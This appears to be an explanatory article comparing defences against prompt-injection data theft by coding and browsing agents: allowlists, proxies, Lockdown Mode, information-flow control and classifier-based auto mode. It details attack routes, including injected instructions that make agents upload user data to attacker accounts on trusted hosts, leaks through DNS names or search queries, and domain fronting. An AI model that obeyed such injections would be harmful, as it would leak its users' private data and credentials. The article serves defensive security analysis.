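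The allowlist row supports the case for enforcement outside the model, because the model obeyed the injection every time and no data left. But the result followed from the setup, and more runs wouldn't have changed it. The list contained four host names, the check required an exact match, and the researchers sent the data to a server they had chosen because it was clearly off the list. The experiment didn't test any of the routes that defeated real allowlists, such as a listed host with public accounts or one that forwards requests. Lan and colleagues acknowledge that attackers could use compromised sites or open redirects, and that they didn't test DNS.

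Some of the paper's other defences also scored zero, but those results are harder to interpret. One filter blocked addresses with suspicious words in the path, including "collect", which is the path in the paper's own sample requests. Another blocked random-looking values, and the model made no attempts while it was in place. The researchers suggest that the model avoided such values because of the monitoring. But a filter on finished requests can't influence what the model writes unless someone tells the model about it, and the paper doesn't mention that anyone did.

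The 88.1% isn't an estimate for current products either, because the researchers tested only one small open model, qwen2.5:7b, with minimal instructions and the secret in plain view. They argue that larger models may be more vulnerable because they follow instructions better, but no injection succeeded in the auto mode evaluation that Anthropic commissioned.

### What a program can send

An image request can carry only as much data as fits in its URL, but an agent that runs code can upload whole files. It can compress or split them first, try another host if one is blocked, or write a new program to send them.

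An agent that runs code can also expose more data. By default, sandboxed commands in Claude Code can write only to the project and a few other folders, but they can read almost the whole computer, including files that hold passwords and keys. Anthropic supplies no built-in list of credential files to protect, so users have to name each one.

Many agents also hold credentials for the services they work with, such as a GitHub token. An injection can make the agent misuse a credential the user gave it or use one the attacker supplies.

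The attacker can therefore use any listed host where a stranger can open an account and store data, even if the attacker can't read the host's logs. The obvious example is github.com, because almost every coding agent needs it. Anthropic warns that allowing it can create a path for exfiltration. Docker, which makes sandboxes for agents from several vendors, gives the same warning about its own network rules.

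### Defaults in three products

The table compares the default settings of Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and GitHub's Copilot cloud agent (formerly the Copilot coding agent). Claude Code appears twice because its two versions differ a great deal.

| | Claude Code on the user's computer | Claude Code in the cloud | Codex in the cloud | Copilot cloud agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is egress limited at the start? | No, the user has to turn the sandbox on | Yes | Yes, after setup | Yes |
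| Hosts permitted at the start | None, and the user decides on each new one | Package registries and other hosts on Anthropic's list | None | GitHub's own hosts, package and container registries, certificate authorities, browser downloads |
| A stricter or finer setting | Refuse unlisted hosts without asking | Leave out Anthropic's list | Allow only GET, HEAD and OPTIONS requests | Allow one path on a host |
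| Outside the limit | Claude's own web tools, MCP servers, exempted commands | MCP connectors | Setup scripts | MCP servers, setup steps |

Codex starts the agent under the strictest limits. A setup script first installs what the project needs, with full internet access. According to OpenAI, Codex then removes any secrets the user configured and, by default, cuts the connection before the agent begins. With that default, the model has no network access or secrets when it reads a stranger's bug report. A malicious library could still steal the secrets during setup, while the secrets and internet access are both available.

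Users who need a connection later can type in their own hosts, allow everything, or choose a preset called Common dependencies. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* lists the preset's 71 entries. They presumably cover subdomains, because the preset includes npmjs.org and pythonhosted.org, while the packages come from registry.npmjs.org and files.pythonhosted.org. If so, google.com allows connections to Google Forms and Apps Script, through which Superhuman and Bard leaked data, and azure.com allows connections to virtual machines that anyone can rent from Microsoft. The preset also includes apache.org, a domain where Rehberger could read server logs.

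Permitting only GET, HEAD and OPTIONS (the methods that normally retrieve something) stops ordinary uploads, but data can still leave in a URL, and a Google Form accepts answers by GET. The rule also blocks some harmless work, such as copying a project over HTTPS with Git, the code-tracking tool, which normally uses POST for this. A proxy can apply the rule to HTTPS only if it decrypts the traffic. Codex's command-line version has a similar read-only mode. According to Daniel Vaughan, this mode disables a second type of proxy connection because the proxy can't check whether an encrypted tunnel is used only for reading.

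Package registries, where programmers download public libraries, are on nearly every default allowlist because few projects work without them. Anthropic lets developers who build their own agents control registry access separately. But registries also accept uploads from the public, so a prompt injection that includes the attacker's registry key could try to make the agent publish the user's files as a package. Even a download-only rule allows small leaks, because npm, the main JavaScript registry, publishes download counts. An attacker who owns a set of obscure packages could use those counts to learn which ones an agent had downloaded.

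Copilot's firewall allowlist accepts either a domain, which includes all its subdomains, or a URL, which limits the agent to one path and everything below it. GitHub says that the firewall covers only processes the agent starts through its command tool and that sophisticated attacks may get past it. When the firewall blocks a request, Copilot posts a warning in the pull request with the blocked address and the command. This helps a reviewer notice an attack, but in a public project it could also publish a password contained in the address or command.

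Until April 2026, the administrators of each repository (a project's store of code) managed the firewall for GitHub's Copilot cloud agent. GitHub's *Organization firewall settings for Copilot cloud agent* (2026) announced controls for a whole organisation, though by default each repository still chooses its own settings and can add its own entries to the allowlist.

Claude Code has more ways around its allowlist than the table shows. If a command fails because of the sandbox, Claude may ask to rerun it outside. The user normally sees a prompt, but a user who has approved all uses of curl, a common download tool, has also approved rerunning it outside the sandbox. If the sandbox can't start, Claude Code by default runs commands without it. An administrator can switch off both behaviours.

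Allowing an agent to read from a host can also allow it to send data there. When a user permanently allows Claude's fetch tool to read pages on a domain, Claude Code adds that domain to the sandbox's list, so commands can upload there too. Anthropic's developer platform links the two permissions in a similar way. A programmer who approves a forum so that Claude can read an answer there has probably not considered that anyone can also post on it.

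### The right host and the wrong account

*Claudy Day* (Luz, 2026) shows that the API of an assistant's own vendor (the interface through which programs use a service) isn't necessarily a safe allowlist entry. It seems like the safest one because only the vendor runs it and outsiders can't read its logs.

Elad Luz and his colleagues at Oasis Security studied Claude's ordinary chat application, which can run code in a sandbox. The sandbox blocked most outside hosts but allowed api.anthropic.com. Customers can store files through that API, and the key in each request determines which customer's storage it uses. The researchers hid instructions, including a key for their own account, in a link that opened a new chat with a prefilled prompt. Claude searched the user's earlier conversations for sensitive material, saved it in a file and uploaded the file to the researchers' account.

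The allowlist worked as written, because the request went to Anthropic. But thousands of customers share that host name, and the proxy had no rule about which of them could receive a file. The fix for rented storage is to list one customer's full host name, which doesn't work here.

The user needed no connected mailbox or other integration, since Claude's memory of past chats was enough. The researchers also found that claude.com would redirect visitors to any address. An attacker could therefore have bought a search advertisement that displayed a claude.com address but led to the prepared chat.

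Oasis Security reported the faults to Anthropic and published on 18 March 2026. In its post, last updated on 27 May, Oasis says that Anthropic has fixed the prompt injection and is addressing the remaining issues. In a later report on Claude's desktop application, Oasis uses the same upload route and describes it as working on a default installation. Fixing the injection closed only one way of giving Claude the instructions, so an attacker who found another could still use the upload route.

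### Credentials that the proxy adds

One remedy is to keep the user's credentials out of the sandbox. In Claude Code's cloud version, a user can store a key together with the hosts that should receive it. Commands never have access to the key, because Anthropic's proxy adds it to requests for those hosts after they leave the virtual machine. On the user's own computer, Claude Code can give commands a placeholder, which a proxy replaces with the real credential in outgoing requests.

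An injection can't get a key directly from an agent that holds only a placeholder for it. But if a user running the agent on her own computer doesn't specify which hosts should receive the real key, the proxy inserts it into requests to every host on the allowlist. If that list includes a wildcard for rented storage, an injection could make the agent send the placeholder to the attacker's storage space, and the proxy would replace it with the real key.

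Hiding the credential also doesn't limit what the agent does with it. An agent that can reach a company's customer database through the proxy can still read or delete records if the account has those rights. Hiding the credential would not have stopped the leak to Oasis either, because that request used the researchers' key.

### Limits on accounts and repositories

The proxy can also check whose data a request concerns. For example, Claude Code's cloud version sends all GitHub traffic through a dedicated proxy, which exchanges a limited credential for the user's real token. This proxy accepts API requests only for repositories that the user attached to the session and refuses others, even public ones. An attacker therefore can't use the API to send a stolen file to a repository they just created.

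Under this rule, the proxy also refuses every request to GitHub's GraphQL interface, presumably because those requests all go to one address and name the repository only inside the query. GitHub's own command-line tool uses that interface to handle pull requests and bug reports, so those commands fail. The rule also doesn't stop the agent from moving data between attached repositories. If a session includes a private project and a public one, an injection could make the agent copy files from the first into the second, where anyone can read them.

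Anthropic could apply a similar rule to its own API. The proxy could replace any key that a command supplies with the user's own, so that every uploaded file ends up in the user's account. Since Anthropic runs both the sandbox and the API, it could also have the API reject requests from the sandbox that carry another customer's key. Vendors whose agents upload to another company's service can only replace the key at the proxy, unless that service offers a way to restrict accounts.

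### Decrypting the traffic

A proxy has to decrypt the traffic before it can replace a key, check a repository or compare a path. It does this by presenting its own certificate to the program in the sandbox and opening a second encrypted connection to the real host. The developer has to install that certificate in the sandbox, and programs that don't accept it will fail. The proxy also becomes a valuable target for attackers, because it handles every password in readable form.

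Decryption also helps against domain fronting, which Anthropic and Docker both say can bypass their allowlists. Large content delivery networks serve many websites from the same machines. A program can ask the proxy for a listed site on one of these networks, then request a different site on it inside the encrypted connection, where the proxy can't see the second name. Some networks block such requests, but developers can't rely on this. A proxy that decrypts the traffic can check that the two names match.

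Claude Code's built-in proxy doesn't decrypt traffic by default. An experimental setting decrypts it to replace credentials, but Anthropic says this adds no content filtering. Companies that want filtering can connect their own proxy. Claude Code's own lists and prompts then stop applying to traffic through that proxy, so the company has to rebuild the allowlist there. Claude Code has two proxy ports for different kinds of connection, and a command can use either. A company that replaces the proxy on only one port has to maintain both sets of rules, because a host that one proxy blocks may be reachable through the other.

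A proxy that reads the traffic can check which account an upload is for much more reliably than it can recognise stolen data. In Lan and colleagues' split attacks, each request carried four characters of the secret, which could pass for routine usage data. An agent that runs code can also encrypt a file before uploading it, which makes the contents look like random bytes, as those of many legitimate compressed files do.

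## Agents that must visit sites nobody listed in advance

An egress proxy protects a coding agent best when the user can name the destinations before the work starts. To fix a bug, the agent may need a package registry, a code host and one documentation site, and it will probably need the same three next month. But if a consultant asks a browsing agent to book a quiet hotel near her meeting in Lisbon for less than €150, the agent may have to read dozens of websites, including hotels' own pages, booking services, reviews and local blogs. Nobody knows which ones until the search results arrive.

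An administrator could list ten large travel sites, but then the agent would never see a hotel that has only its own website. She could also add each host when the agent needs it, but entries needed for one afternoon would stay on the list for years. If, for illustration, each host had an independent 2% chance of letting strangers read what it receives, a list of five would have about a 10% chance of including at least one such host, and a list of 100 would have about an 87% chance. The chance might well be higher for travel sites, because review sites and forums exist to publish what strangers write.

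The consultant's agent also meets all three of Willison's conditions for data theft. It reads her calendar, reads text from strangers, and sends a request to an outside server whenever it opens a page.

### Browsing agents that use the owner's logins

Browsers' same-origin policy normally stops a script on a hotel's page from reading the user's mail in another tab. An agent built into the browser can read both pages, so an attacker can use a prompt injection on the hotel's page to ask the agent for the mail.

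In January 2026, the security firm Trail of Bits published *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities*, which reports tests of several browsers with built-in agents. It doesn't name the products because their makers declined to coordinate disclosure. When these agents opened a page, they automatically reused the user's cookies, the small files that keep someone logged in. In one test, a planted document made an agent read the user's name from a page on a service where the user had an account and send it to an outside address. In another, a malicious Instagram message made the agent collect contact names or pieces of other messages when the user asked for a summary.

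Limiting the agent to well-known hosts didn't stop the leaks. The researchers had an agent look up an invented subdomain of wikipedia.org that contained the stolen data, so anyone watching the user's unencrypted DNS traffic could read it. They also had it run Google searches that combined the data with very rare words. Google shows website owners which searches led to their pages, so an attacker whose page contains those words can read the rest of the search. This means a search engine isn't safe to allowlist either. Willison recounts that in September 2025, Abi Raghuram had already shown that an injection could leak a client list through the web search of Notion's agent, which accepted a full URL as a search term.

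Trail of Bits gives no success rates, so its tests show which attacks were possible, but not how often they would succeed. *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, an April 2026 study from the University of Washington, supports the main finding. It examined seven such browsers, which differed widely. In the least restrictive ones, a website whose injection succeeded could use the agent to get around the same-origin policy.

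Trail of Bits proposes extending that policy to agents. The browser would record the origin of everything the agent loads and limit its later requests accordingly.

| What the agent has loaded | Requests it may make | Effect on the hotel search |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Any | It can open one hotel's website |
| Pages from one origin | Only to that origin | It can check that hotel's rooms but can't open another hotel's website |
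| Pages or files from several origins | None | It can only answer from what it has |

Search results come from many websites, so Trail of Bits would allow a search only at the start. Presumably the agent could not then open any of the results. The firm calls the approach flexible, and it would be for a question about a single website, but it rules out comparing two hotels, which is the purpose of the consultant's request.

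### A new list for every task

Google's Chrome takes a less strict approach. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, describes "Agent Origin Sets", which Chrome creates separately for each task. Whenever the agent proposes a new origin, a gating function decides whether that origin is relevant to the user's request. The gating function doesn't see web content, so text on a web page can't influence it directly.

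The design has two sets of origins. The agent may read pages from the first set, and may also click and type on pages from the second. For the Lisbon trip, thirty hotels and review sites could go in the first set and one booking service in the second. Chrome would keep the model from seeing content embedded from any other origin, such as an advertisement on a hotel's page. Because the sets last only for one task, they don't grow over the years as the consultant's own list would.

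Reading a page also sends a request, so an injection could try to put the client's address into the URL of a page on a permitted site. Chrome therefore allows URLs written by the model only if they are known and public, much as ChatGPT's public-index rule does.

Google's first version was simpler than the design and tracked only the set of origins on which the agent may act, because Google wanted to see how the limits affected real tasks before tightening them. The agent could still read pages outside that set, so this version did not yet hide unrelated content from it.

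The gating function also has to judge relevance from limited information. If an attacker registers a domain that sounds like a Lisbon guesthouse, it has a fair chance of looking relevant to a hotel search. A limit on origins also doesn't prevent leaks within one site. If the agent may type on a site with public reviews, an injection can try to make it post the consultant's plans as a review. A separate model, the User Alignment Critic, checks each proposed action against the user's goal and might catch this, but it relies on a model's judgement rather than a list. Parker reports continuous testing with automated attacks but gives no results, and offers researchers up to $20,000 for showing a breach.

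### Saved pages instead of the live web

In OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, ChatGPT browses only saved copies of pages, so no live request leaves OpenAI's network and nobody has to decide which sites to trust. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) announced the mode on 13 February for organisations' accounts, and personal accounts began to receive it in June. OpenAI describes it as a setting for a small group, such as executives and security teams, and says most users don't need it.

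The consultant could use the mode to learn which districts of Lisbon are quiet, but she couldn't rely on it for Thursday's prices, because a saved page may be weeks old. She also couldn't hand over the search, since the mode switches off Deep Research and Agent Mode, the two features for long tasks on the open web. ChatGPT may also stop showing images in its answers.

Connected apps need separate decisions. On personal accounts, Lockdown Mode blocks live access to outside services and any app action that conflicts with its protections. In a company's workspace, an administrator chooses which apps and actions to allow. OpenAI's help page *Lockdown Mode* advises against actions that write to a trusted app if an attacker might see the result. For example, guests from outside the company may be able to see an entry in a trusted calendar app.

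Lockdown Mode doesn't affect Codex's network access, and the help page says it can't guarantee that no data will leak. Users can also turn it off for a single chat, and someone annoyed by outdated prices will probably do so just before the assistant reads strangers' websites in that chat.

Willison likes that the limits don't depend on an AI system, which an attacker could mislead. He also infers that ChatGPT's default settings don't robustly protect against a determined attacker. His inference is fair at least for short secrets, since the choice of which pages to open from the public index can still reveal a login code.

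### Asking before data goes somewhere new

Outside Lockdown Mode, ChatGPT still has its confirmation prompt for newly composed addresses. OpenAI explains such limits by comparing an agent to a customer-service worker who can grant refunds. The employer expects some customers to lie successfully, so another system limits how much one worker can give away. Similarly, OpenAI doesn't rely on spotting every deceptive email. It says filters on incoming text usually miss well-developed injections, because recognising one is as hard as recognising a lie, often without the necessary context.

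Chrome also asks before the agent visits banking or medical sites, signs in with a saved password, buys something or sends a message. It identifies the banking and medical sites from a fixed list of sensitive sites.

Such questions protect only people who read them. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of the agent's permission prompts. This doesn't prove carelessness, since most of the commands are presumably harmless. But when Anthropic planted dangerous commands in an experiment, testers blocked about 17% of them early in a session and only about 5% after seeing 50 or more prompts.

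Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code submits for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. They may reject many plans for being bad rather than dangerous, but they seem to read the plans. For the Lisbon trip, this favours asking the user once before the booking, showing the hotel's host name and the details it will receive, over asking about each of thirty websites.

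### Labels that follow the data

Information-flow control decides by what a request contains and not only by where it goes. The system labels each piece of data with the people allowed to read it, and anything the agent derives from that data inherits the restriction. If Anna, Ben and Carla may read one document, and Ben, Carla and David may read another, only Ben and Carla may read a summary of both. In general,

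readers(summary) = readers(first document) ∩ readers(second document).

Before the agent sends anything, ordinary code checks that every recipient is allowed to read the data. A URL from a public search result has no restrictions, so the agent can open it on any host without a list of approved websites. If a prompt injection gets the client's address from the calendar added to that URL, the URL inherits the calendar's restrictions and the code blocks the request.

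A second label records whether data comes from a trusted source, because a planner that reads a hostile page may choose harmful actions. CaMeL, a 2025 design from Google DeepMind, keeps the planner from reading such pages. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), one model sees only the user's request and writes the whole plan as a short program. A separate interpreter runs the program, while a second model without tools reads the untrusted pages. The interpreter tracks each value's sources and permitted readers and checks them at every tool call. A hostile page can change a value, such as a hotel's name, but it can't add a step to the plan.

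*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes Microsoft's version, FIDES, in which the planner works one step at a time. FIDES stores untrusted results in variables, which the planner can pass on without seeing their content. The planner may open a variable if necessary, but FIDES then treats all the planner's later decisions as untrusted and blocks many actions. The planner can also get a yes-or-no answer about a page from an isolated model. That answer carries one bit, which is too little to hold an instruction.

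The researchers tested FIDES with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 user tasks and 36 attack goals in four simulated settings. After removing misjudged cases, they counted 152 successful attacks against an ordinary agent and none against FIDES with its checks on. The next table shows the share of tasks each agent completed when not under attack.

| Setting | Ordinary agent | Ordinary agent with label checks | FIDES with label checks |
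|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |
| Average of the four | 84.3% | 41.9% | 50.0% |

FIDES completed more tasks than an ordinary agent under the same checks, but far fewer than an agent without any checks. On travel tasks, the checks did not lower the ordinary agent's result, because many of those tasks used tools that the policy allowed even after the agent had read untrusted text, as long as it sent no private data. FIDES did worse on travel tasks because GPT-4o handled the variables badly. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger model, its travel result rose to 68%.

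The zero also depended on how Costa and colleagues chose the labels. They marked a kind of data as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it. Outside a benchmark, people have to choose the labels without knowing where the attacks will come from.

Sources disagree on how much this protection reduces task performance. According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL stops nearly all AgentDojo attacks with comparable task performance. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, cite the CaMeL and FIDES papers and report that such systems complete up to 30% fewer tasks. They add that the comparison isn't quite fair, because earlier tests counted a task as failed when the system blocked an action, even though a real system could have asked the user to approve it. The unprotected agent did everything without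 asking.

Kolluri and colleagues count how many approvals an agent needs, on the assumption that users would otherwise have to approve every consequential action. On AgentDojo, basic label checks reduced approvals by a factor of up to 1.5 without reducing the number of tasks completed. Their agent, Prudentia, takes the rules into account when planning, which cut approvals by a factor of up to 1.9. It can also ask the user to vouch for a whole document, so the user answers one question instead of ten for an email that contains ten tasks.

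That saves effort but makes the single answer much more important. A user who vouches for an email with a hidden instruction has approved everything that follows from it. The experiments counted only harmless tasks and assumed people would approve correctly, so they don't show how often users would make this mistake.

Requests like the consultant's are also hard to handle with labels. A search for hotels near her client's office reveals the client's location to the search engine, which isn't a permitted reader of her calendar. Kolluri and colleagues' system allows such a request if the agent decided on it before untrusted text reached the planner, so the first search can go ahead. If the planner then opens a hotel's page and wants to search again near the same address, the system has to stop or ask her.

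FIDES doesn't track what an observer can learn from which pages the agent opens, so a choice among fixed URLs can still leak private data. Costa and colleagues leave this channel open on purpose, because closing it would mean forbidding nearly every outside request after the agent had read anything private.

Agents that click through websites are harder to protect than agents that call well-defined tools. Code can check the recipient when an agent calls an email tool, but a click at a position on the screen could do anything. For this reason, *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapted CaMeL's design to such agents without its checks on data. The planner had to foresee every situation, such as a cookie notice or a failed login, before seeing the screen. An average plan had about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 on AgentDojo.

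On OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary computer tasks, the system kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models. A hostile page couldn't add steps to the plan, but it could mislead the model that reads the screen and so steer the agent into a branch that suited the attacker, such as one that led to a malicious website. On the open web, CaMeL's design still controls the agent's steps, but it no longer has the check that stops private data from leaving.

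### Better models instead of lists

Anthropic's auto mode takes a competing approach in which models judge each action and a fixed list matters less. Its classifier can consider context. For example, it checks whether an upload would go to a public or a private repository, which a list containing github.com can't distinguish. Anthropic also built it never to approve sending secrets or code to outside parties, even if the user asks.

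The best evidence for this position is a test in which Trajectory Labs ran 72 attack scenarios ten times each. Anthropic hadn't seen the scenarios, and a successful attack would have caused serious harm, such as leaked private data, fraud or stolen credentials. The agents used plain browser tools without the safeguards of the companies' own browser products. Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 resisted all 720 attempts in auto mode, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol fell for 5.83% of the attacks in Codex's comparable mode and 19.03% with full access.

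The test gives more evidence about the Claude models than about the classifier, because auto mode had almost no successful attacks to prevent. When Anthropic's latest models ran without auto mode, the attacks succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average. That is about two successes in 2,160 attempts if each of the three models faced all 720.

Also, Trajectory Labs had optimised the attacks against the older Claude Opus 4.7 rather than these models. A real attacker can buy access to the current model and refine an injection on it.

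The classifier did less well when tested directly. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted harmful actions into records of real coding sessions. The classifier missed 12% of these actions at first and 7% after Anthropic improved it. It also missed 11% of the dangerous commands in the experiment with paid testers. This is still much better than human approval, but Anthropic says that auto mode doesn't eliminate risk.

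A classifier may find nothing suspicious in the malicious package that Willison (2026) describes. Its instructions are to fetch some files with a helper program before running the tests. The programmer asked for the tests, and fetching files first is normal, but the helper is malicious and sends away all the data it can find.

An allowlist that includes the package registry wouldn't stop the download, but it would stop the helper from contacting the attacker's own server, even if nobody had noticed the helper was malicious. The attacker would then need a listed host with public accounts or some other weakness.

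Later in August, Rehberger reported an attack on auto mode with Opus 5 that he says works 80% of the time. Willison (2026) accepts a reader's point that this wasn't a classic prompt injection, because the files around Claude misled it into running harmful code and it never followed hidden instructions. In a few runs, Claude noticed the malicious program and tried to stop it, but auto mode blocked the attempt. Rehberger recommends running unattended coding agents in a sandbox with restricted egress and no credentials.

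### Dividing the trip in two

Restricted egress works for a coding agent but would block the hotel search. The advice to keep credentials and private data away from the agent still applies, and Willison draws the same lesson from the auto mode results. Trail of Bits suggests running an agent's tools in a separate browser that has none of the user's logins.

The consultant could start her agent in such a browser and tell it only the district, the date and the price. It could visit any website, since an injection could expose little. The agent would return a table of hotels with prices and ratings, and she would choose one. A second agent would book it using her account and payment card, and could access only that hotel's site or the booking service.

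This arrangement works only if the second agent doesn't read the first agent's notes, which could contain a prompt injection from a hotel's page. Software can restrict the table to numbers and short names, as FIDES restricts answers to fixed types. She still has to check that the chosen hotel is real, because an attacker's fake guesthouse could have the best price in the table. The first agent also can't see her loyalty discounts or the hotels she has liked before, so she has to account for those herself or tell it about them.
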